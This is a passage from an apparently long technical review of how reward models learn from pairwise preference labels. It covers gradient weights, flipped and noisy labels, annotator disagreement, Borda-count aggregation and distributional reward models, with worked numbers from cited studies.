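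During training, a pair's weight falls as the model fits it. If the code and safety pairs each train their own score layer with the vectors held fixed, the code pair's gap has reached only −0.93 by the time the safety pair's has gone from −1 to 2. The safety pair's weight is then 0.12 and the code pair's is 0.72, but the safety pair still has the longer gradient, 2.4 against 1.4. The code pair's gradient becomes the longer one once the safety pair's gap passes about 2.6. A pair whose vectors are far apart can therefore keep a strong influence on the model well after the model has learned to rank it.

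If the data are separable, so that some setting of the parameters ranks every training pair as labeled, the gaps keep growing, because each doubling of w from such a setting lowers the loss. Contradictory labels prevent this unless the network memorizes them. With fixed vectors, the growth is slow because the weight at a large gap is about exp(−Δ). Under gradient descent, the gap therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, by roughly 2.3 for every tenfold increase in steps.

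In a real reward model the vectors change as well, and Hong and colleagues found that most of the growth comes from them. They trained six Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on about 51,000 UltraFeedback comparisons, labeled by a strong existing reward model. The length of w stayed near its initial value of 1. The representation distance, which they tracked in two 3-billion-parameter models, grew steadily and became more uneven from pair to pair. A growing distance lengthens ∇Δ, which partly offsets the falling weight, so the logarithmic estimate probably understates how fast scores spread.

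Hong and colleagues argue that the uneven growth of these vectors is the main reason reward models lose accuracy on unfamiliar data. As evidence, they showed that accuracy consistently fell when they added loss terms that push chosen scores even higher and rejected scores even lower. But removing scale from the comparison, by dividing the reward gap by the overall size of the two scores, also reduced accuracy in every test.

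As a remedy, they propose adding a penalty proportional to the square of the batch's mean score. They say it restrains extreme scores, but that explanation relies on an error in the printed gradient, which has each response's own score where the batch mean should be. The penalty pushes every score in the batch equally, and a batch with scores of 50 and −50 incurs no penalty. They did measure a smaller spread of vector lengths with the penalty, but the reason is unclear. On RM-Bench, which tests subtle differences, the strongest setting raised accuracy on hard pairs from 47.8% to 55.7% and lowered it on easy pairs from 88.4% to 81.9%. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 70.1% to 70.0%.

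*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) prevents runaway gaps differently, by adding a term to the loss that keeps predictions close to a prior distribution. The paper proves that the loss on each comparison then has a single minimum at a predicted probability below 1, so the gap there is finite, though not necessarily calibrated.

### Why a large weight may not correct the ranking

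The calculations so far treat each comparison alone, but each training step combines the gradients from a whole batch. Updating the score layer on one comparison changes another comparison's gap in proportion to the dot product of their difference vectors. If the two vectors point in partly opposite directions, improving the fit to one comparison worsens the fit to the other.

Correctly ranked pairs can make a misranked pair worse even when their gradients oppose its gradient only weakly. The misranked code pair discussed earlier has a weight of 0.73 and a distance of 2. Suppose the model also trains on correctly ranked pairs with a gap of 2 and a distance of 20, and the cosine between each one's difference vector and the code pair's is −0.1, so that they are almost perpendicular. The code pair's own gradient raises its gap by 2.9η, while each of the other pairs lowers it by 0.48η. Seven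 of these pairs are enough to lower the gap overall, so the code pair becomes more misranked despite its large weight. Xie and colleagues analyze only the sizes of gradients and leave their directions to future work.

DPO faces a further obstacle. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) trained three language models with DPO on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They checked whether each model gave the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one, which differs from checking the sign of the reward gap. In the run they present in detail, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model had corrected fewer than 10% of its initially wrong rankings when it reached its lowest validation loss. Further training corrected more, but by then the model was overfitting.

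The cause is how DPO defines the gap. Let c be the amount by which the reference model's log-probability for the rejected response exceeds that for the chosen one. Whatever c is, the comparison starts with a weight of 0.5. Chen and colleagues prove that the trained model gives the chosen response at least as high a probability only once the comparison's loss has fallen to −log σ(βc), which means a gap of βc. The weight therefore shrinks long before the ranking changes. With β = 0.1 and c = 20, the gap must reach 2, where the weight is 0.12. With c = 50, it must reach 5, where the weight is 0.007.

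Perfect training wouldn't always help either. If 70% of annotators prefer the chosen response, the calibrated gap is log(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85. With β = 0.1, that gap shifts the difference in log-probabilities by 8.5 in favor of the chosen response, which is too little to overcome a c of 20.

A conventional reward model has no reference term, so a comparison keeps a weight above 0.5 for as long as the model misranks it. The 10% figure therefore doesn't show how often reward models correct their mistakes. It also doesn't directly measure how well DPO works, because longer responses tend to have lower probabilities regardless of quality. Chen and colleagues don't recommend their ranking measure for judging models. They found that late in training it rose while a GPT-4 judge preferred a smaller share of the model's responses.

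### What clipping and Adam change

Developers rarely apply the raw gradient. With global gradient clipping, they compute the batch's average gradient and shrink it to a set limit if it is longer than that. This scales every comparison's contribution by the same factor, so the code and safety pairs keep their ratio of one to ten. But clipping reduces the influence of batches with unusually long gradients relative to other batches.

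In the Gemma and Unified-Feedback setting, clipping at 5.0 raised the RewardBench average from 72.25 to 72.69. It raised Reasoning from 75.41 to 77.96, about half of NormBT's gain in that category. Xie and colleagues report identical results in every category for clipping at 3.0 and for standardizing the final-layer vectors. One of the two rows is probably a copying error, so neither is safe to rely on.

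Adam, a widely used optimizer, keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second. If every gradient halved, the numerator and denominator would eventually halve too, and the steps would return to their former size. As the weights on the comparisons fall late in training, Adam therefore shrinks its steps less than plain gradient descent does, unless the developer lowers the learning rate. On separable data, this can make the reward gaps widen faster.

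Adam rescales the update to each parameter after the gradients from different pairs have been added together. When two pairs act on the same parameter, the pair with the larger gradient therefore still dominates. Adam can help a close pair only where that pair affects parameters that the far-apart pairs hardly affect. Xie and colleagues trained with stochastic gradient descent and momentum, which has no such rescaling, so their results don't show how much NormBT would add under Adam.

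### Reward models that reason before scoring

Some newer reward models write out an assessment of a response before scoring it. Feng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling*, derive the gradient for a model of this kind. It writes its reasoning, then faces the question of whether the response is good, and its probability of answering "Yes" serves as the response's Bradley-Terry strength. If that probability, averaged over possible lines of reasoning, is p⁺ for the chosen response and p⁻ for the rejected one, the gradient is

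−[p⁻ / (p⁺ + p⁻)] · (∇log p⁺ − ∇log p⁻).

The bracketed factor is σ(−Δ) with Δ = log p⁺ − log p⁻, the same weight as before. The second factor now covers both the final judgment and the reasoning that led to it, so a misranked comparison also changes how the model reasons. The researchers estimate p⁺ and p⁻ by sampling several lines of reasoning for each response. Their printed formula for the estimated weight has the chosen response's total in the numerator, but the derivation requires the rejected response's.

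Because p⁺ can't exceed 1, rating the chosen response higher can lower this weight only so far. If the model answers "Yes" with a probability of 0.95 for the chosen response and 0.90 for the rejected one, the weight is 0.49. For the weight to fall to 0.1, the rejected response's probability must be a ninth of the chosen one's, even if both responses are good. Earlier methods trained such models by reinforcement learning, with a reward for picking the preferred response. Feng, He and their coauthors criticize these methods for giving every comparison equal weight, including those the model has already learned.

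## How wrong labels take over the gradient

Early in training, when the model disagrees with a label, the model is usually wrong, and the comparison's large gradient weight helps correct it. As the model improves, flipped labels account for more of the remaining disagreements. Wrong labels can then have most of the gradient weight even if they are a small share of the data.

### The weight on flipped labels

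Suppose annotators flip each label independently with probability ε, and the model has learned to score the better response above the worse one by Δ in every comparison. A correctly labeled comparison then has a reward gap of Δ and a weight of σ(−Δ). A flipped one has a gap of −Δ and a weight of σ(Δ), which is exp(Δ) times as large. The total weight on flipped labels, divided by the total weight on correct ones, is therefore

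ε · exp(Δ) / (1 − ε).

Each additional unit of gap multiplies this ratio by 2.7. The table gives the flipped labels' share of the total weight.

| Flip rate ε | Δ = 0 | Δ = 1 | Δ = 2 | Δ = 4 | Gap at which the share reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 3% | 7% | 36% | 4.6 |
| 10% | 10% | 23% | 45% | 86% | 2.2 |
| 20% | 20% | 40% | 65% | 93% | 1.4 |
| 30% | 30% | 54% | 76% | 96% | 0.8 |

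Real flip rates are hard to measure. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, collected published estimates and put the usual range at 20 to 40%. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, checked five datasets with a tool that flags suspicious labels. It flagged 6% of UltraFeedback, 39% of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and 48% of SHP, another set of human preferences. Such figures count every label that conflicts with another judge or model, so they include honest disagreement and errors by that judge or model as well as flips.

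### Random flips shrink the gaps

The takeover is self-limiting if the flips are random and the model can't memorize them individually. If a fraction ε of labels is flipped, the gradients from correct and flipped labels cancel when the predicted probability matches the share of correct labels, so σ(Δ) = 1 − ε, or Δ = ln((1 − ε)/ε). With 10% of labels flipped, the gap settles at ln 9, about 2.2. If the gap grows past the balance point, the flipped labels outweigh the correct ones and push it back, but never below zero as long as ε is under one half.

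This calculation assumes that careful annotators would all agree. If their preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model instead, with a true reward gap of s, the share of labels favoring the better response is (1 − ε)σ(s) + εσ(−s), and the fitted gap that minimizes log loss is the log-odds of that share. With 10% of labels flipped (ε = 0.1), true gaps of 1, 2, 4 and 6 become fitted gaps of 0.78, 1.42, 2.05 and 2.18. The order stays the same, but the fitted gaps for 4 and 6 differ by only 0.13.

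Wrong labels can even reverse the order of two responses that annotators compare only indirectly. Suppose A is truly 4 points better than C, and annotators compare the two directly. B is truly 3 points better than C, but annotators compare each of them only with X, which is 1.5 points below B and 1.5 above C. If 10% of labels are flipped, the fitted scores put A 2.05 points above C and B 2.24 above C, so B wrongly ranks above A. This happens because the flips shrink the single 4-point gap by more than they shrink the two 1.5-point gaps combined.

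*How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) distinguishes uncertain judgment from careless labeling, and the two affect scores differently. In the paper's model of uncertainty, an annotator prefers the better response with probability σ(s/ω), where s is the true score gap and a larger ω means a less decisive annotator. Log loss then fits a gap of s/ω, so every gap shrinks by the same factor and the scores keep their proportions. Unlike random flips, the wrong labels in this model are concentrated on near-ties.

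*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the annotator and trained smaller reward models on up to 300,000 of its comparisons, in one pass with log loss. In the noisy version, 33.6% of the labels contradicted the annotator's own scores. The researchers drew each label from the Bradley-Terry probability instead of flipping labels uniformly, so most contradictions fell on pairs with similar scores.

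Aouad and colleagues then measured the highest reward that best-of-N selection could reach, according to the annotator model. With both clean and noisy labels, this reward grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation with clean labels and 95.1% with noisy ones. These percentages measure how well the curve fits, not how much the noise reduced the reward. The experiment shows that log loss works well when a third of the labels are contrary but follow the model it assumes, which is a weaker result than showing that it works well when a third are careless.

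*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested uniform flips directly by training reward models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data with between 0 and 50% of the labels swapped. The mean reward gap halved at 16% flips for DeBERTa, an 86-million-parameter model, and at 33% for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2-2B. Accuracy changed much less, falling by only 0.9 points at 10% flips. DeBERTa's accuracy stayed above 61% until 30% of labels were flipped.

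Wu suggests that the larger model was more robust, but the Gemma models may have been overconfident. If predictions stay calibrated to the noisy labels, each fitted gap is at most 1 − 2ε times its value under clean labels, so the mean gap should fall by at least half when 25% of the labels are flipped. The Gemma models kept wider gaps than that. With three training runs and a standard error of 3.2 percentage points, the evidence for overconfidence is suggestive at best.

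### More labels can offset random flips

Flipped labels cancel out only on average, so the number of comparisons matters. Suppose a reward model must learn a rare distinction, such as whether a citation is real, from five relevant comparisons. If annotators flip 25% of labels, most of the five labels will be wrong about one time in ten. With 25 comparisons, most will be wrong about three times in a thousand.

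Fisher information can be used to compare how much a noisy label and a clean label reveal about a preference. Near a tie, a label with flip rate ε carries (1 − 2ε)² times the information of a clean label, which is 64% at a flip rate of 10%, 25% at a flip rate of 25%, and 4% at a flip rate of 40%. Flips remove a larger share of the information in clear cases. When 98% of careful annotators would agree, a flip rate of 10% leaves only 12%.

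One reason is that flips make the gradient fluctuate most where the answer is clear. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) derives this for models that grade single steps of a solution with yes-or-no labels, and the algebra carries over to comparisons. If the correct probability is q and the model already predicts it, the average squared gradient weight is

(1 − 4ε) · q(1 − q) + ε.

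Suppose the reward model predicts that annotators prefer one response with probability q, and that this is their true preference rate before any labels are flipped. At q = 0.5, the mean squared gradient with respect to the reward difference is 0.25, whatever share of labels is flipped at random. At q = 0.98, flipping 10% of labels raises it from 0.02 to 0.11.

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) trained ordinary log loss models as baselines for their own method. These baselines provide useful evidence on the effect of the amount of data. The researchers randomly swapped the labels of 25% of Unified-Feedback comparisons and made two passes through the data, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters. The table gives accuracy in percent.

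| Base model and comparisons | RewardBench, original labels | RewardBench, 25% flipped | Held-out data, original labels | Held-out data, 25% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, 40,000 | 64.5 | 61.1 | 68.8 | 66.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 40,000 | 75.7 | 67.5 | 74.5 | 71.2 |
| Gemma 2B, 400,000 | 68.2 | 67.3 | 72.1 | 69.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 400,000 | 77.5 | 76.4 | 76.6 | 74.5 |

With ten times as much data, flips lowered RewardBench scores by only about one point. Both models trained on 400,000 comparisons with flips also beat their counterparts trained on 40,000 without them. This is consistent with 400,000 labels at 25% flips carrying about as much information near a tie as 100,000 clean ones. More data helped less on the held-out comparisons, where flips still lowered scores by 2.1 and 2.6 points.

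With 40,000 comparisons, most of the damage from flipped labels to the newer Gemma model was in Reasoning, where its score dropped from 75.0 to 53.0. Its Chat score fell only from 96.1 to 95.9. Reasoning pairs tend to have small representation distances and therefore weak gradients, which may make them more vulnerable to noise. But single category scores are unreliable here, since flipping labels raised the older Gemma model's Reasoning score from 65.3 to 71.9 with 400,000 comparisons.

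*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), which trains reward models on graded preferences, reports a similar overall drop in accuracy. Making half the labels arbitrary lowered average RewardBench accuracy from 84.3% to 75.7%. An arbitrary yes-or-no label is right half the time, so making half the labels arbitrary is roughly comparable to flipping a quarter of them.

Researchers had already seen in work on DPO that damage accelerates as the flip rate approaches one half. In 2024, Gao and colleagues trained a 770-million-parameter T5 model on summarization and dialogue. A larger reward model supplied the labels and judged the results. They measured the win rate, which is how often the trained model's responses beat those of the starting model. Adding ten percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points when noise was below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%.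 Training still helped at 45% noise but did harm at 50%. Stronger regularization, through a larger β or more dropout, generally failed to reduce the damage.

Im and Li later gave a theoretical account of this pattern for DPO and related losses. They assume that the final-layer vectors form two clusters with opposite correct answers. If the clusters are tight and far enough apart, the test error stays near zero until the flip rate is close to one half, and a larger dataset lets the flip rate get closer before the error rises. With less separation, the number of comparisons needed grows at least as fast as 1/(1 − 2ε)², which matches the exchange rate above.

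They tested the prediction on two sets of statements about AI behavior, training Llama-3.1-8B at flip rates from 0 to 50%. Accuracy held up to higher flip rates on statements about acausal trades, whose clusters were 18.3 apart, than on statements about removing safety precautions, whose clusters were 5.1 apart. Both tasks amount to sorting statements into two classes, which is much simpler than scoring open-ended responses, and the experiments didn't include separate reward models.

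### Memorized flips

A network can exceed the cap on the score gap by memorizing individual labels. Suppose an annotator marked the worse of two summaries as better, and one of them contains an unusual name. As long as the network ranks the pair correctly, the flipped label keeps a large weight in the gradient. The network can fit that label by learning to raise or lower the score when that name appears, without changing its ranking of other summaries.

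Once the network has memorized a flipped label, that pair's weight in the gradient shrinks. The label then no longer counteracts the correctly labeled comparisons, so their reward gaps can grow past ln((1 − ε)/ε). The model becomes more confident about new responses than such noisy labels justify, and any irrelevant features it has learned can distort those responses' scores.

Pan and colleagues argue that ordinary training "inherently" forces a reward model to memorize noise. They study models that rate one response at a time, with a flip rate ρ that can differ between responses, and show that the expected loss is

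(1 − ρ) · (loss on the true label) + ρ · (loss on a wrong label).

Memorization comes from fitting a finite set of labels with a flexible network, which the expected loss doesn't capture. This identity also holds for a model too simple to memorize anything, so it doesn't establish memorization. With log loss and yes-or-no labels, the sum is smallest when the model gives the true label a probability of 1 − ρ, which still favors the right answer if ρ is below one half.

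Im and Li's theory also leaves this out, because it covers only the early part of training, before the loss has fallen far from its starting value. Repeated passes over the data are the obvious danger. In a single pass, each label's gradient is computed before the network can have memorized that label, although the network can still learn a response's score over several updates if the response appears in several comparisons. Aouad and colleagues made one pass, Duan and colleagues made two, and *Beyond Binary Preferences* made five, but their models and data differ too much to show how much harm the extra passes did.

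### Flips that favor one kind of response

Random flips lower the model's confidence, but flips that depend on the response can teach it a false preference. Suppose annotators skim and favor longer answers, so they flip 5% of labels when the better response is longer and 30% when it is shorter. The gradients from correct and flipped labels then balance at a reward gap of ln 19 ≈ 2.94 in the first case and ln(7/3) ≈ 0.85 in the second.

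The scores that produce these gaps give the better response 1.90 points for quality and the longer response a bonus of 1.05 points for length. The model still ranks these pairs correctly, but when two responses differ in quality by less than 1.05 points, it scores the longer one higher. Collecting more labels from the same annotators only makes the estimate of the length bonus more precise.

Im and Li expect their result to hold with the average flip rate when flip rates differ between comparisons. The length example shows that this isn't true in general. If its two cases are equally common, the average rate is only 17.5%, yet the learned scores reverse some rankings. The average is enough only when the differences in flip rate are unrelated to features the model can detect.

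Experiments have produced conflicting results on how much the type of noise matters. Gao and colleagues compared random flips with two kinds of noise that flip close pairs more often, and found no significant difference in harm at the same noise rate. Wu found a large difference. Flipping the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward gaps nearly destroyed the signal in both of his model families, while flipping the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact.

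These results differ partly because Wu reversed every label in the targeted group, while the noise Gao and colleagues used still gives close pairs the correct label at least half the time on average. When more than half the labels for a recognizable kind of comparison are wrong, a reward model trained with log loss learns the reversed order for that kind.

It is harder to explain why flipping close pairs did more harm in Wu's experiment. At the start of training all pairs have similar weights, and in a simple linear model each pair pushes along the true reward direction in proportion to its true gap. If the gaps follow a bell curve around zero, the 30% of pairs with the widest gaps account for 58% of the total push, and the 30% with the narrowest account for 7%. Flipping the widest pairs should then reverse what the model learns, and flipping the narrowest should do little. Wu's gaps may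 therefore measure something other than the true difference in quality. The experiment is good evidence that it matters which pairs are flipped, but weak evidence that flipping close pairs is always worse.

Assuming that every label is equally likely to be flipped can also backfire. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) tested noise that depends on features of the behavior being compared, using simulated control tasks rather than language. In most settings, training without correcting for noise did better than a leading noise-robust method. They also found that language models' labeling errors resemble this kind of noise.

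### Warning signs in a training run

A trainer can log the share of gradient weight on misranked comparisons at almost no cost, because the loss already requires every reward gap. For each comparison, call the probability that the model gives to its preferred response the model's confidence, σ(|Δ|). Then, for any set of n comparisons,

(weight on misranked pairs − weight on correctly ranked pairs) / n = mean confidence − accuracy.

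The misranked share is above 50% exactly when the model's confidence exceeds its accuracy, where accuracy means agreement with the recorded labels. For the earlier batch of 100 comparisons, both sides of the equation equal 0.13.

The trainer has to measure the share of gradient weight on misranked pairs using comparisons the model hasn't trained on yet. In a single pass, each new batch works if the trainer records the reward gaps before the update. On later passes, if the share falls well below 50% on the training data but stays above 50% on held-out data, that suggests memorization. A share near 50% doesn't rule out flipped labels, because a model calibrated to noisy labels also has half its gradient weight on misranked pairs.

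Held-out log loss can show overconfidence that accuracy does not. If a model ranks 75% of pairs as labeled, with a reward gap of 1 on those pairs and −1 on the rest, its average loss is 0.56. Widening the gaps to 2 and −2 raises the loss to 0.63, and widening them to 4 and −4 raises it to 1.02, but accuracy stays at 75%. With the widest gaps, the model predicts preferences worse than one that scores both responses in every pair equally, which has a loss of 0.69.

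Flipped labels in the held-out set also distort these measures. A model that ranks 80% of pairs correctly agrees with only 65% of the labels if annotators randomly flipped a quarter of them. A small test set with carefully checked labels separates model errors from label errors.

To look for wrong labels, the trainer can check the model's calibration by grouping held-out comparisons by confidence and measuring how often the labels agree with the model in each group. If agreement levels off at 90% as confidence rises to 95% and then 99%, one explanation is that about 10% of the labels were flipped at random. Another is that the model is making confident mistakes. Inspecting some of the labels that disagree with the model would help distinguish the two. Repeating the check separately for short and long preferred responses can reveal flips that depend on length.

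The mean reward gap is worth recording when a new batch of annotations arrives. In Wu's experiments, it fell steadily as the flip rate rose, while accuracy hardly changed. Wu could detect a 10% flip rate statistically by training several models on each version of the data, but this required a version known to be clean. A narrower gap may be the calibrated response to noisier labels, so it isn't a defect in itself.

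Rising reward during best-of-N selection doesn't show that the selected responses are getting better. Wu sampled 64 responses to each of 200 prompts and used reward models trained at different label-flip rates to select among them. Even with the model trained on 50% flipped labels, the selected responses' scores rose as the number of candidates grew. But a model trained on the original labels scored those responses no higher than randomly chosen ones.

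## What annotator disagreement does to the learned reward

When annotators disagree about a pair of responses, each label may correctly record that person's preference, which a flipped label does not. But the reward model has only one reward gap for the pair, and its size depends on whether the trainer keeps each person's label or only the majority's.

### Four labels on one comparison

Suppose four people compare responses A and B, and three prefer A. Let Δ be A's score minus B's. If the trainer keeps all four labels, their gradients cancel when the predicted probability that A is preferred, σ(Δ), equals 3/4, the share of labels favoring A. Δ therefore settles at ln 3, about 1.1.

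If the trainer keeps only the majority label, log loss keeps widening the reward gap between A and B, as it does for any pair with a single label, because no labels for B remain to counter this. At a gap of 4, the model gives A a 98% chance of being preferred, although one person in four preferred B.

When four labels split two-two, their gradients cancel at a reward gap of zero. A trainer who wants one label must drop the pair, record a tie or pick a winner by some rule. If the trainer picks a winner, training widens the gap in an arbitrary direction. Ties are common in MultiPref, a public dataset of about 10,000 comparisons, each labeled by two crowdworkers and two screened experts. *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports that the two experts disagree 50.1% of the time, so the expert "majority" depends on a tie-breaking convention for about half the dataset.

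Four labels give a rough estimate of what people in general prefer. If the population is evenly divided, four random annotators have a 50% chance of splitting three to one and a 12.5% chance of all agreeing. The reward gap of ln 3 that fits a three-to-one split is therefore a noisy estimate for any single pair, and the model has to average over many similar pairs.

### What annotators disagree about

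In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied the individual labels behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 comparisons, and three to five annotators rated the helpfulness of each response from 1 to 5. The researchers call a comparison diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better, unless every label was a tie or a slight preference. They found that 39% of comparisons in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were diverging.

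To find out why, they read random samples of the divided comparisons and sorted the causes into ten categories. One comparison can have several causes, so the columns below add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% |
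| Refusal over safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal over the model's capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both responses refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that factors such as verbosity, complexity or how an underspecified prompt is interpreted influenced more than 75% of disagreements. In one underspecified prompt, the user tells the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server. In one response the model describes itself as a robust server, and in the other it prints a command prompt.

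The 75% of disagreements may still include mistakes. The categories describe how the two responses differ, and a careless annotator can also choose wrongly between a long answer and a short one. When three of the researchers classified the same comparisons, their agreement was moderate (a Cohen's κ of just under 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

Next they trained reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct with log loss, using either the majority label or each annotator's label as a separate example. For held-out comparisons, the table gives each model's mean confidence in the response it scores higher.

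| Held-out comparisons | MultiPref, majority | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority | HelpSteer2, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed preference | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Agreed tie | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Divided | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Divided, with strong preferences on both sides | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

When annotators disagree, the models favor one response about as strongly as they favor the better response when annotators agree. With majority labels on MultiPref, the preference is slightly stronger when annotators disagree.

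On MultiPref, a language model used as a judge also declared a winner about as often when annotators disagreed (74% of comparisons) as when they agreed (73%). A developer who gets all the labels from a language model may therefore see no sign that people would disagree.

### Why keeping every label was not enough

Keeping every label did make the model well calibrated on average. On MultiPref, the model trained on all labels had a mean confidence of 64.7% and agreed with 64.8% of individual labels. The model trained on majority labels had a mean confidence of 76.2% but agreed with only 66.3%.

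A reward model can be calibrated on average even if its confidence is about the same for divided and agreed comparisons. A confidence of 0.66 can be reasonable for a divided comparison, since a three-one split corresponds to a probability of 0.75 and an even split to 0.5. The clearer fault is the low confidence of 0.67 for comparisons in which no annotator contradicted the majority.

Part of the problem may be that no set of scores fits all the label shares, as with the three responses in the earlier example. Suppose response A explains an idea with a worked example, B gives a short definition, and C adds a clumsy sentence to that definition. Of 100 annotators, 60 want the example and rank the responses A, B, C. The other 40 want brevity and rank them B, C, A. If all of them label every pair, the scores that minimize log loss are 0 for A, 0.31 for B and −1.24 for C.

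| Comparison | Share of labels | Fitted prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

Unanimous labels push the scores of B and C apart, and A's score has to fall between them. The model ends up nearly as confident about A over C, where people split 60 to 40, as about B over C, where they all agree. More data or a larger network wouldn't help, because these are already the best available scores.

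Real networks have other difficulties. The model must predict from the text alone whether people would disagree about a pair it has never seen, and it may not learn much about that from ten thousand comparisons with a few labels each. The definition of a diverging comparison may also contribute, because it leaves out pairs on which everyone's preference was slight. The divided group therefore probably contains many pairs that differ conspicuously, for instance in length. Such pairs may have a large representation distance, which allows a wide reward gap. Zhang and colleagues did not test these explanations against one another.

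### One score for a mixed population

In the example, the reward model trained with log loss ranks B above A even though 60 of 100 annotators prefer A to B. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) attributes such results to hidden context, its term for anything that affects the labels but isn't part of the model's input. Hidden context includes the annotator's identity and the instructions the annotator followed.

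A reward model trained with log loss provably ranks responses by Borda count, an 18th-century voting rule. A response's Borda count is the average share of labels it wins against the other responses. In the example, this is 60% for A, 70% for B and 20% for C. The proof assumes unlimited labels, comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, and a model that can give each response any score.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof that a response with a higher Borda count (a larger average share of labels won) must have a higher score. At the minimum of the log loss, the gradient terms for each response's score cancel, so the average share of labels that the response wins must equal the average share that the model predicts for it. The predicted average rises with the response's own score, so a response that wins a larger share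 must have a higher score.

Borda count can rank responses differently from average utility, because a comparison doesn't record how strongly an annotator prefers one response to the other. Suppose the 60 annotators who want a worked example value A, B and C at 10, 2 and 1, and the other 40 value them at 1, 3 and 2. The average utilities are then 6.4, 2.4 and 1.4. A has the highest average utility and wins a majority in every comparison that includes it, but log loss ranks B first.

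Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, but the few who need the grant lose a great deal if the chatbot omits it. Training the reward model with log loss on all these users' preferences leads the chatbot to omit the grant.

A different loss wouldn't solve this in general. The same researchers prove that no deterministic method can always recover the ranking by average utility from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) extends the result to populations with two or more types of user whose choices vary smoothly with the reward gap. Recovering that ranking requires some information about who gave which label or how strongly people feel.

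The Borda ranking also depends on which responses are in the pool. Without C, A would score 0.41 above B. Adding C, a slightly worse copy of B, puts B 0.31 above A, because B wins every comparison with its copy. Halpern, Micha and their coauthors warn that language models easily produce many near-copies of the same answer, so how responses are sampled can influence which answer the reward model favors.

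Majority labels would avoid the reversal here. They lead to the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by the number of majority contests they win, and A wins both of its contests. But the 40 annotators in the minority then have no effect on any comparison where the groups differ, and the reward gaps grow without limit. Some people would also defend the Borda result, since nobody ranks B last. Borda count tends to favor broadly acceptable responses over ones that a narrow majority loves, though critics say this rewards blandness.

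### Reward models that predict a spread

A distributional reward model gives each response a range of rewards instead of one score. In the simplest version it predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each response. If the rewards are normally distributed and independent, the probability that a random annotator prefers A to B is

Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A pair can now have a wide difference in means and still divide people, if the spread is wide as well.

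In 2023, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, without labels showing which of the two qualities each annotator had been asked to judge. They then tested the models on pairs of one safe and one harmful response to prompts designed to get around safety training. An ordinary log loss model preferred the harmful response in 25.1% of pairs. A distributional model, which predicts a range of rewards for each response, did worse when they compared mean rewards, at 32.1%. When they instead scored each response by the first percentile of its rewards, the rate fell to 13.4%, because a low percentile penalizes responses that one kind of annotator rates badly. With this scoring, accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the log loss model.

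Zhang and colleagues use more of the information in the labels. Their model treats a reward difference of less than 0.5 in either direction as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant preference. Training fits the predicted share of each label to the share of annotators who chose it. If the mean difference is 1 in favor of A, the model predicts that about 0.1% of annotators will prefer B when the standard deviation of the difference is 0.5, and about 31% when it is 3. The model also allows the rewards of the two responses to be correlated, and training sets this correlation higher when more annotators call the pair a tie.

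The mean-and-spread model rates a comparison as more divided when the difference in means is small relative to the spreads. AUROC measures how well this works. It is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen divided comparison as more divided than a randomly chosen agreed one, and guessing gives 0.5. On MultiPref, the mean-and-spread model reached 0.615, against 0.458 for log loss with majority labels. On HelpSteer2, a related model that predicts the distribution of the 1-to-5 ratings reached 0.648, against 0.482. The mean-and-spread model ranked responses as accurately as log loss did on both datasets.

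About half the gain in AUROC from 0.458 to 0.615 comes from reading the baseline's gaps in the wrong direction. The log loss model's gaps were slightly wider for divided comparisons, so treating wide gaps as a sign of division would have given 0.542. An AUROC of 0.615 is also too low for reliable detection, and the log loss models were trained without the distinction between slight and significant preferences.

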